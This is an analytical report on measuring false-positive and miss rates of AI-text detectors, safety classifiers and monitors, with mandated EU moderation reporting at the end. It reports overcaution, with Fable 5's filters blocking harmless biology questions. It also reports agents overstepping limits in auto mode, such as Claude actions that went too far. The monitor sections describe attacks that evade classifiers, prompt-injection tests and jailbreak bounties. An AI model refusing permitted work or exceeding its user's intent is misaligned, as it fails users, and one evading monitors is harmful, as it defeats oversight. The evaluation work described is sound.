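The best-known evidence that these error rates vary between groups comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023). They ran seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese forum for people preparing for the TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information Ecosystems* (2025).

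Liang and colleagues suggested that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict the next word. AI-written text and writing with a limited vocabulary both tend to have low perplexity. The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers used ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though AI had written part of the text.

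Al Ali and colleagues ran Plagramme on the same essays more than two years later. It wrongly flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. The TOEFL rate was much lower than in 2023, when the best of the seven detectors wrongly flagged 48%, but it was still high. Perplexity no longer explained the gap between the two groups, since it was almost unrelated to Plagramme's scores.

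The researchers found no consistent bias against non-native speakers of Czech. The AI detector Plagramme wrongly flagged 2% of their essays as AI-written, and 1% of essays by native schoolchildren. The non-native essays were harder for a language model to predict, probably because Czech has many word endings to get wrong and misspelt words are unpredictable. A false-positive rate for non-native writers of English therefore can't be used as the rate for non-native writers of Czech.

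Apparent differences between groups can have trivial causes. Another detector that Al Ali and colleagues trained seemed to favour native speakers, wrongly flagging 28% of the schoolchildren's essays and 48% of those by non-native speakers. The schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary ones, the detector wrongly flagged 58% of the schoolchildren's essays.

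The TOEFL essays and the American ones also differ in topic and in the writers' ages, so language alone may not explain the gap. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing non-native researchers' manuscripts before and after professional English editing. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false-positive rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%. A detector that flags every manuscript probably has an unsuitable default threshold, so the top of that range may reflect settings more than style. But editing changed the rates even when the author and content stayed the same. It raised LastDE+'s false-positive rate from 19.9% to 27.3% and lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%. Elsewhere the paper gives a larger fall for MAGE, 13.0 points, so the exact size is uncertain. The manuscripts came from Wordvice, the editing company where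 Jeong works.

If the rates for each group hold, a buyer can calculate an overall rate for any mix of groups by weighting each group's false-positive rate, *f<sub>g</sub>*, by its share of the honest writers, *w<sub>g</sub>*:

$$f = \sum_g w_g f_g$$

If Plagramme wrongly flags 23.1% of honest essays by writers like the TOEFL group and 0% of those by other writers, a college where the first group writes 10% of honest essays would wrongly flag 2.3% of all honest essays. A language school where that group writes 60% would wrongly flag 13.9%. This is a good reason to publish results by language, as Tuzhykov did for Tuteliq's API, but a buyer still can't do the calculation for a group that wasn't in the test.

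### New rules and settings

Changing the threshold moves both error rates in predictable directions, and a developer who has published the error rates at every threshold has already accounted for this. Other choices are easier to overlook, such as how to treat the verdict of "Mixed" that Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return for text they judge to be part human and part AI. Epoch AI counted this verdict as a miss when AI had written the whole passage. Counting it as a detection would lower Pangram's miss rate on imitated writing from 10.1% to 6.1%. A university that investigates "Mixed" essays therefore has a lower miss rate than one that ignores them, even with the same software.

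A tight limit on answer length can make a classifier fail completely. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked three reasoning models to score prompts for harm, limiting each answer to 16 tokens (short pieces of text). The models used up the limit on hidden reasoning, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. The software filled in a default score each time, so an operator might not have noticed that the classifier wasn't working.

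A new policy changes which items a classifier should flag, and no setting on the classifier can correct for that. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) added a rule that an AI assistant must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its answer contains nothing harmful. Two of the three safety classifiers they tested had never learned this rule. On one dataset, these two had recall about 12 points lower for violations of the new rule than for violations of the rules they had learned.

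### Noticing a change without new labels

Operators rarely get true labels as items arrive, so a classifier can get worse without anyone noticing. Its scores are always available, though, and a sudden change in them may be a warning. Leong tested a monitor that keeps the first 100 or 200 scores as a reference and compares them with the latest 100 or 200, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{latest}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|$$

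*F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest scores are, *D* is at least 0.3. Leong ran 50 streams of ordinary prompts, recorded the highest *D* in each, and set the alarm at a level that about 3% of the streams exceeded.

The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four safety classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window sizes, with 20 random repetitions of each combination. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, known attacks on language models, or prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. Leong paired every run with a stream of prompts that had no shift.

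The monitor sounded an alarm in all 800 runs, but in 68 it did so before the shift began. That leaves 732, a raw detection rate of 91.5%. In another 38 runs, the alarm came at the right time, but the paired clean stream also triggered one. Excluding those leaves 694 runs, or 86.8%. With the smaller window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the shift on average.

These are good results for detecting an abrupt change, but they don't show that the monitor can detect when a classifier is making more mistakes. Most of the new prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. In one of the five conditions, Leong's software cut texts off after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two-thirds of the supposedly harmful examples, and the alarm still went off.

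The reverse failure, in which the monitor misses real errors, is more dangerous. Leong also used 22 attacks built to make one of the classifiers, DeBERTa, give harmful prompts the low scores of harmless ones. The monitor tracking DeBERTa's scores failed to detect the attacks in 38 of 40 runs. Operators would most want to know about these mistakes, but the mistakes leave the scores looking normal.

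Harmless variety in the prompts can also set off the monitor. When Leong mixed in creative writing, code and long conversations, false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4% of the streams. Resetting the alarm level using a sample of the mixed traffic brought them down to 2.6%. A change also has to be large to set off the alarm. In a simulation, about 20% of the incoming prompts had to come from the new source before the monitor detected it at least 80% of the time. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, harmful prompts could become a hundred times as common and still make up only 1% of the traffic, far below that 20%.

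### What it costs to find out what went wrong

Sandoval and Topcu train a small model on a classifier's internal activity to predict how likely each verdict is to be wrong, with separate versions for items the classifier passed and items it blocked. Averaging these probabilities over the passed items gives an estimate of the share the classifier should have blocked. The estimate needs no new labels as long as the probabilities stay accurate, but new kinds of traffic can make them inaccurate too. Sandoval and Topcu therefore use the estimate as an alarm, and pay for labels when it goes off.

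They tested the alarm on Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier, by gradually adding one of ten categories of harm that their small model hadn't seen in training. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. On their schedule, about 400 items from the category would have arrived by then. The simpler monitor of scores also detected the new category in all 100 runs, typically at 13.4% of traffic. It raised no false alarms on 90 clean streams, while the new method raised 14. An operator who only wants an alarm has little reason to prefer the more complicated method.

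In a separate set of 100 simulated episodes, each alarm led to an audit. The operator collected 300 labels to update the small model and another 300 to check it, and could collect more in up to three further attempts. The median number of labels used was 600, the mean was 870 and the maximum was 1,500. A language model did the labelling in the experiment. At a minute per label, a person would take about 14 and a half hours to produce 870 labels.

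The update passed the check in 79 of the 100 episodes. Passing meant only that recall and wrongful blocks were within five percentage points of their earlier levels, and in 35 of those 79 episodes recall was no better than before the update. With 300 labels, the standard error of the recall estimate was 3 to 7 points, so the check could easily pass a bad update or reject a good one. When the researchers allowed as many labels as their data could supply, the update passed in 87 episodes.

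The researchers also ran five sequences in which new categories arrived one after another. Two of the sequences ended when a new category arrived and no alarm went off. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the operator could not have told whether the new category was harmless or the monitor had failed.

### Why misses are harder to count

Suppose 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier misses 10% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones. Out of a million items, it catches 90 harmful ones, misses 10 and raises about 100 false alarms. One person can check all of the roughly 190 flags in an afternoon and calculate the precision. Dividing the number of false alarms by the million items also gives a close estimate of the false-positive rate, because almost every item is harmless.

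The 10 misses are among the other 999,810 items. A random sample of 100,000 of those items would contain about one miss on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. At a minute per item, checking the sample would take one person about ten months of full-time work. If the reviewer found exactly one miss, the 95% confidence interval would run from less than one miss per million items to about 56. Since the classifier caught 90 harmful items, its miss rate could then be anywhere from under 1% to almost 40%.

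The usual remedy is to look where misses are most likely, such as among items the classifier scored just below its threshold for flagging. Suppose 10,000 of the roughly 1,000,000 unflagged items scored close to the threshold, and these include 8 of the 10 misses. If reviewers check all 10,000, plus a random 10,000 of the rest, they will find those 8 misses. A random 20,000 of all the unflagged items would contain 0.2 misses on average.

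To estimate all misses, the reviewers count each miss from the second group 99 times, since each item they checked there stands for 99. Design-based supervised learning uses the same weights, which work only if the reviewers recorded how they chose the items. The estimate is right on average, but about 98% of the time the reviewers find no misses in the second group and put the total at 8. By the 3/*n* rule, the items they didn't check could then contain up to about 300 more misses, which would make the miss rate 77%. Sampling by score therefore finds misses with little checking, but it can't rule out a large number of them among the items with low scores.

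A low score is not reliable evidence that an item is harmless. Sandoval and Topcu found that their classifiers tended to give confident "safe" verdicts to the harmful items they missed. A version of their method that used only the scores caught far fewer of these misses than the one that used internal activity. In Leong's experiment, successful attacks lowered DeBERTa's scores to about 0.01, as far below the threshold as the score of the most innocent message.

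A second classifier can help choose which low-scoring items to check. Of 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe, Llama Guard 3's scores differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm on 37, and Text-Moderation's did on 46. The alarm threshold was set to flag 5% of clean prompts, so the pool for reviewers to sample from would include about 50,000 harmless items per million. Sampling from this pool would be much more efficient than sampling from the whole million, but it would miss harmful items that both classifiers score as safe. Only a random sample of all low-scoring items would give those a known chance of being checked.

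### When to measure again

Operators should measure error rates again whenever the developer releases a new version, the threshold or policy changes, or a new group of users arrives, not only on a fixed schedule. For AI-text detectors, the release of a new language model is also a reason to measure again, because Plagramme missed many of Llama's texts. An alarm from a monitor should also lead to a new sample, but the lack of an alarm doesn't show that the old rates still hold.

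Between these events, how often to measure depends on how many items the operator can label. With 300 truly harmful items and a recall of 90%, the margin of error is ±3.4 percentage points. If recall were measured weekly on that many items, a fall to 80% would be clear, but a fall to 88% would be hard to tell from random variation. An operator can label a smaller random sample every week and combine several months of results, which gives a more precise rate but delays noticing changes. If harmful items are very rare, even a year of labelling may only put an upper limit on the misses, and the operator should publish that limit instead of a miss rate.

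The sample should come from recent traffic and include both flagged and unflagged items, with a known chance of selection for each. Reviewers should apply the current policy without seeing the classifier's output. It also helps to rerun the classifier on the old test set. If its results have changed, the developer has probably updated it, which Epoch AI warns can happen without notice. If its results are the same but the new sample gives different error rates, the traffic or the policy has changed.

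AI-text detectors are also hard to test on recent texts, because nobody can be sure who wrote them. Plagramme flagged 4% of the Czech thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT and 11% of those from 2023 to 2025. It is unclear from the abstracts alone whether the increase came from students using AI or from more false alarms. Testing only on old texts avoids this uncertainty, but people's writing changes, and they may pick up phrases from the AI text they read. A university could measure the current false-positive rate for its own students by having some of them write essays under supervision each year. To get the upper limit on that rate below 1%, it would need about 300 essays by different students with no false alarms.

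## Whether safety filters and monitors should publish what they miss

Counting a safety filter's misses takes far more labelling than counting its false alarms, and the developer may also worry about who will read the result. Developers mostly publish figures on how often their filters interrupt people, and even those are easy to misread.

### What a refusal rate measures

In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced filters called constitutional classifiers. They learn from examples of allowed and forbidden content, which a language model writes from a list of rules. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested a version whose rules covered chemical weapons on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The filters raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant,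 according to Anthropic's announcement post, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

The rate depended heavily on the rules and the threshold. Similar classifiers whose rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%, and an earlier prototype refused about 44% of traffic. Invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking that prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to all the forbidden test questions. The 0.38-point figure comes from a different filter than the one they tested.

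*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version. In a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. A shadow deployment normally means recording a classifier's verdicts without acting on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries" and says it is 87% lower than the original system's.

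Both descriptions are doubtful. The paper defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries, including any harmful ones. The older figure of 0.38 percentage points came from whole conversations, with a narrower set of rules and different traffic. In the paper's comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third.

A refusal rate is the share of queries a filter refuses, so it includes both correct refusals and false alarms. Suppose a filter has 90% recall and refuses 0.05% of queries. If 1 query in 10,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate is about 0.041% and most refusals are mistakes. If 1 in 2,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate is about 0.005% and nine refusals in ten are correct. When harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate can hardly exceed the refusal rate, so a refusal rate of 0.05% means the filter refuses few harmless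 queries. But the refusal rate doesn't measure recall. A filter that let every harmful query through and refused 0.05% of harmless ones would also have a refusal rate of about 0.05%.

Cunningham and colleagues measure protection by how many serious attack methods testers found per thousand attempts, counting a method as serious if it worked on more than five of eight test questions. The figure fell from 0.019 for the previous generation to 0.005 for the new system. It doesn't show how often any of those methods works, so it isn't a miss rate. The counts are also small, with 13 methods in 695,000 attempts for the previous generation and 1 in 198,000 for the new system. If the two systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 15% of the time.

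### How two stages change both errors

The new system has two stages. A probe that needs little computing time checks every exchange by reading the model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% of them to a stronger classifier. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges passed on end in a refusal. The operator can set the probe's threshold low because a false alarm usually only adds a little computing time, which the user doesn't notice.

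The drawback is that the system can't refuse an exchange that the probe never passes on. If *f*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>1</sub> are the probe's false-positive rate and recall, and *f*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are those of the final decision on the exchanges it receives, the rates for the whole system are:

$$f = f_1 f_2, \qquad r = r_1 r_2$$

When a second stage reviews what the first stage flags, it clears some harmless items and some harmful ones. It therefore reduces false alarms but adds misses, compared with blocking everything the first stage flags.

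Anthropic has published the false-positive and miss rates of a different classifier, which has two stages. It is used in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on a user's computer, and it decides whether to block a command instead of asking the user to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the false-positive rate was 0.4% and the miss rate was 17%. The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. Readers who saw only the false-positive rates would not know that adding the second stage had increased the miss rate.

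### From one exchange to a whole session

People experience a filter over a session, and a low rate per exchange adds up. If each harmless exchange has an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in *n* exchanges is:

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

A false-alarm rate of 0.05% gives a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm over 200 exchanges. The 0.38 percentage points came from whole conversations, so that rate gives a 53% chance over 200 conversations. For auto mode, a rate of 0.4% gives a 55% chance over 200 checked actions. When an action is blocked, Anthropic has the agent look for another way to do the task, and a person takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The rate would be intolerable if each false alarm ended the session.

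False alarms are unlikely to be independent. A toxicologist may trigger a filter all day while a novelist never does. At a false alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange, a session of 200 exchanges has 0.1 false alarms on average. If false alarms come in bursts of ten, only about 1% of sessions have any, but those sessions may be useless. Developers who publish a rate per session should therefore also report how many flags an affected session has.

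Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define both errors for a whole sequence. Their monitor gives the output a safety score *s<sub>t</sub>* at each step *t* and raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. The two risks are:

$$\text{false-alarm risk} = P(s_t < \lambda \text{ at some step} \mid \text{safe sequence})$$

$$\text{missed-detection risk} = P(s_t \ge \lambda \text{ at every step} \mid \text{unsafe sequence})$$

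The operator chooses a limit ε for one of these risks. To limit false alarms, the operator collects *n* safe sequences and picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

$$\frac{\text{false alarms} + 1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

With 99 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, the threshold may cause at most four false alarms. A limit of 0.05% would need at least 1,999 safe sequences with no false alarms. This rule keeps the risk below ε on average over possible calibration samples. A stricter version keeps the risk below ε for nearly every sample, but it sets a more conservative threshold and usually needs more data.

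In the experiments on harmful content, the monitors kept false alarms within the limit on both datasets, but recall differed widely. It was close to 100% on one dataset, where the scores came from a model trained on that dataset. It stayed below 80% on the other, a set of conversations in which testers tried to get harmful answers, where the scores came from Llama Guard, which had not been trained on that data. Similarly, in a test on mathematics with the false-alarm limit near 30%, a monitor using scores from a dedicated checking model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions, while one using the language model's own word probabilities caught about half. Two developers could therefore truthfully promise the same false-alarm rate even if one's monitor missed far more than the other's.

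The promise also assumes that new sequences resemble the ones used for calibration. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary users who want help with homework, but not for someone who keeps changing their approach until it works. Schirmer and colleagues list a lack of robustness to such people among their method's limits.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that safeguards would stop everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biological capabilities. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this would happen in less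 than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned the filters cautiously, so they would catch some harmless requests.

Complaints began within hours, according to the Italian technology site IlSoftware.it. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz said that standard cancer terminology had triggered the filters. Anthropic disabled the model after a US export-control order on 12 June. When it returned around the start of July, users posted screenshots of the filters flagging questions about mitochondria and how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly (NDTV Profit, *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*, 2026). In a small, unreviewed test on the website seconds0, the classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions (36%, 95% interval 28% to 45%). The test's author warned that this rate could change, because Anthropic could retune the classifier at any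 time.

These reports don't contradict the 5% figure. If 3% of sessions concern biology and all of them fall back to the older model, while 1% of other sessions do, the overall rate is only 4%, yet biologists would find the new model useless. The 5% also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the constitutional classifiers, because it counts sessions rather than exchanges. If flags are independent, a 5% session rate means that about 0.5% of exchanges are flagged when sessions have ten exchanges, but 0.026% when they have 200.

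Anthropic confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. By that rule, flagging the caterpillar question was correct, even though it was harmless. Developers who publish a false-positive rate therefore need to say whether "positive" means harmful or merely covered by the rule. Anthropic then rewrote the rules, retrained the classifier and reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in testing. Constantin noted in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the filter still blocked work with both good and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

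Neither the launch announcement nor the August post gives a miss rate. At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had found no compliance with harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, but it did not report how many requests the partner had tried. A public bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. In the August post, Anthropic says only that it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

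The same 85% cut in blocked queries could be a great improvement or a serious loss, and Anthropic would report the same figure either way. Suppose the old filter blocked all of 100,000 biology queries, 10,000 of which it should have blocked, and the new one blocks 15,000. The new filter might catch all 10,000 and raise 5,000 false alarms, or it might catch 5,000, miss the other 5,000 and raise 10,000 false alarms.

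Fable 5's misses may also have led to its suspension in June. According to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, the model was suspended because Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity protections. NDTV Profit mentions only the government's national security concerns. If Punto Informatico is right, no figure about fallbacks could have revealed the filter's most important known failure.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with adjusted safeguards. Anthropic says the new model has fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, and that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. A buyer can't tell from these statements how much false positives fell, or whether a critical jailbreak exists that hasn't been found.

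### Monitors with published miss rates

Anthropic has been more open about auto mode, where the main danger is that an agent will do more than its user wanted. For example, an agent asked to tidy up a project's old branches might delete some that colleagues still need. Anthropic and outside testers have measured the misses in several ways.

| Test | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Claude that went too far | 52 | 17% |
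| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements | not stated | 7% |
| Outside stress test on four kinds of maintenance task | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. The sample had only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. That explanation is more useful to a customer than the rate, because the customer can respond by giving the agent precise instructions.

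Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which paid testers made the decision that the classifier replaces, which is whether to allow a command. In each of 1,053 sessions, researchers swapped one ordinary permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused only about 5%. Auto mode's 11% miss rate looks bad in isolation but very good beside those testers' rate of about 95%. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users.

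The outside stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave a very different result. The test varied how precise each request was, how much damage it could do and how risky it was. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions that the researchers judged dangerous, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, because fixed rules let some actions through without a check. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Another Claude model did the first round of labelling, with people checking its verdicts, and many of these cases depend on what a vague request permits, so other labellers might get a lower miss rate.

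The 17% and the 81% can both be accurate, because they describe different sets of actions and the 81% includes a part of the system that the 17% may not.

A monitor with a perfect test score may still miss attacks. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could make the agent act against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4%. But the attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios, and if repetitions of a scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. The result is also weak evidence about the monitor, because only 0.09% of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded without the monitor.

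### The argument over disclosure

Anthropic describes auto mode, which has a 17% miss rate, as a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent without any checks, and arguably a step back for people who carefully review every command. Users can judge whether it would be an improvement for them because the post gives both error rates. The 85% figure alone is not enough to judge Fable 5's biology filter in this way.

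Outsiders can often measure false alarms, as in the test with 120 questions, provided users can see when the filter acts. IlSoftware.it reports that one of Fable 5's safeguards originally weakened answers about building advanced AI systems without telling users, and that Anthropic made it visible after protests. Misses are much harder for outsiders to measure, since they would need a good set of dangerous requests and somebody qualified to judge the answers, so publishing only false alarms leaves out the error that people are least able to check.

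Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 without strict filters, so users who now fall back to the older model 5% of the time would otherwise have used it 100% of the time. He wants the fallback rate to come down to 1% and then 0.1%, but understands why the company prioritises avoiding misses. This is a good defence of a cautious threshold, but it relies on the filter catching enough dangerous requests to justify the false alarms, and readers would need some measure of misses to judge that.

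The main objection to publishing a miss rate is that attackers adapt. Cunningham and colleagues write that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, for example, blocked more than 95% of synthetic attacks in an automated test. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week. Nobody got past the classifiers on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The average miss rate on older attacks no longer applied to anyone who knew that method.

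A low published rate could make customers and regulators too confident. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate on Apollo Research's attacks isn't the rate on real traffic. Those attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects the agent to do unprompted, so the figure may well be too high for ordinary use. For a filter that determined people are trying to beat, a rate from old attacks is more likely to be too low.

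Publishing what a filter misses could also help someone who wants to misuse a model. Anthropic's August post describes sophisticated actors who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, although it doesn't give this as a reason for leaving out a miss rate. If a filter had an independent 5% chance of missing each attempt, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting through at least once, and knowing the rate might encourage them to keep trying. But they would also set off about 19 alarms, which gives the developer a good chance to suspend the account. One overall rate adds little to what people can learn by trying. A table of misses by subject or type of attack is much riskier, because it shows which attempts are most likely to get through.

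Comparisons between products could direct people to the weakest one, but companies already publish such comparisons when the results favor them. Anthropic's post reports an attack success rate of 5.83% for OpenAI's competing agent and zero for its own.

These objections have much less force for auto mode than for a filter on weapons research. An overeager agent isn't studying the monitor's weaknesses, and the users who would benefit from a warning are the people the agent might harm. For a weapons filter, the objections justify withholding the details of misses but not every measure, since a developer can publish a miss rate and state that it applies to a dated set of attacks. The developer can also report how much effort a successful attack took. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers needed 30 hours to find the one serious method against their final system. Effort depends on who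 is trying, however. Participants in their bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for an earlier two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### Disclosure to auditors

A developer could give an independent auditor the detailed results, including which subjects and attacks cause misses. The auditor would publish only a summary, with the overall miss rate, its uncertainty interval, the date and the kind of test.

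Anthropic's work with Apollo Research comes close to this. Apollo gave Anthropic some successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on the withheld attacks. Auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Because Anthropic hadn't seen these attacks, it couldn't have achieved this by memorising the answers. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%, and the public learned this without seeing the attacks.

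Anthropic's post doesn't say how many attacks were in Apollo's sets, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. Anthropic also announced the results itself, and a developer that controls the announcement can leave out bad results. A more independent audit would report the number of attacks and have a signed agreement, made before the test, to publish the figure whatever it turns out to be.

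Auditors also need better access than ordinary customers have. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because the model refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older model. Some organisations also withheld their private prompts because Anthropic required users to let it keep data for 30 days. An auditor measuring misses would have to send many dangerous requests without being suspended, see the classifier's verdict on each, and keep the test set from the developer.

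The August change to Fable 5 would have suited such an audit. An auditor could have run the old and new biology classifiers on the same 500 hidden questions that both ought to block, then published the two recall figures without the questions. At a recall of 95%, each figure would have had a margin of error of about two percentage points, small enough to show whether the 85% cut in fallbacks came with a large rise in misses.

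## What compulsory reporting of error rates has produced

Anthropic can choose which of its filters' errors to make public, but large online platforms in the European Union no longer have that choice for the classifiers that moderate what people post. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since 17 February 2024, requires companies to report on any automated moderation they use, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Article 15(1)(e)). Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break those indicators down by official EU language (Article 42(2)(c)).

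The Act doesn't specify which indicators to use, and early reports varied widely in format, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) therefore introduced a template, compulsory since 1 July 2025, in which companies report accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each type of moderation system. In a second form, they explain in words how they calculated the figures, how much violating content people saw and, where possible, how the errors vary between groups. The form lists the miss rate and the false-positive rate as examples of what companies can add.

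So Davy's complaint that platforms' EU reports count actions without judging them is no longer entirely fair. It still holds for decisions made by people, because companies can choose whether to describe the accuracy of their human reviewers. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), automation made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of ordinary (unpaid) content in the EU in the first half of 2025. It made 99% of the removals for spam but only 15% of those for bullying and harassment, so the compulsory error rates are of little use for judging most bullying removals.

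### What the platforms reported

The first reports to use the template came out in February 2026 and covered July to December 2025. A second round followed in August. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight large social media platforms. These are the overall figures for automated moderation:

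| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

The law has made companies report figures they had not volunteered. Meta still leaves recall out of its worldwide figures, but under the EU template it reported recall of 52% for Facebook and 73% for Instagram.

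The table also gives a good reason not to publish accuracy alone. Facebook reported 100% accuracy and YouTube nearly that, yet by their own figures Facebook's automation missed about half of the violating content and YouTube's missed almost all of it. Facebook's 100% must be rounded, because a classifier that misses anything is less than 100% accurate.

### Which items the figures describe

If accuracy, precision and recall all come from the same two-by-two table, a reader can use them to calculate what share of the items in that table were truly positive.

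Let π be that share, *a* the accuracy, *P* the precision and *r* the recall. The misses make up π(1 − *r*) of all items. The correct flags make up π*r*, and there are (1 − *P*)/*P* false alarms for every correct flag. Misses and false alarms together are all the errors, so:

$$1-a = \pi(1-r) + \pi r\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

Solving for π gives:

$$\pi = \frac{1-a}{(1-r) + r\,\dfrac{1-P}{P}}$$

For the message classifier, with an accuracy of 94.95%, a precision of 15.4% and a recall of 90%, the formula gives the correct prevalence of 1%. Trujillo and colleagues don't make this calculation, but applying it to the figures they collected gives:

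| Platform | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| Facebook | at most about 1% |
| YouTube, user content | 1.1% |
| Instagram | at most about 1.7% |
| LinkedIn | about 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 59% |
| Pinterest | 74% |
| X | 75% |
| TikTok | 96% |
| Snapchat | 145% |

The limits for Facebook and Instagram assume that Meta rounded to the nearest whole percentage point, so that "100%" means at least 99.5%. Because of rounding, the share for LinkedIn could be anywhere from 3% to 11%.

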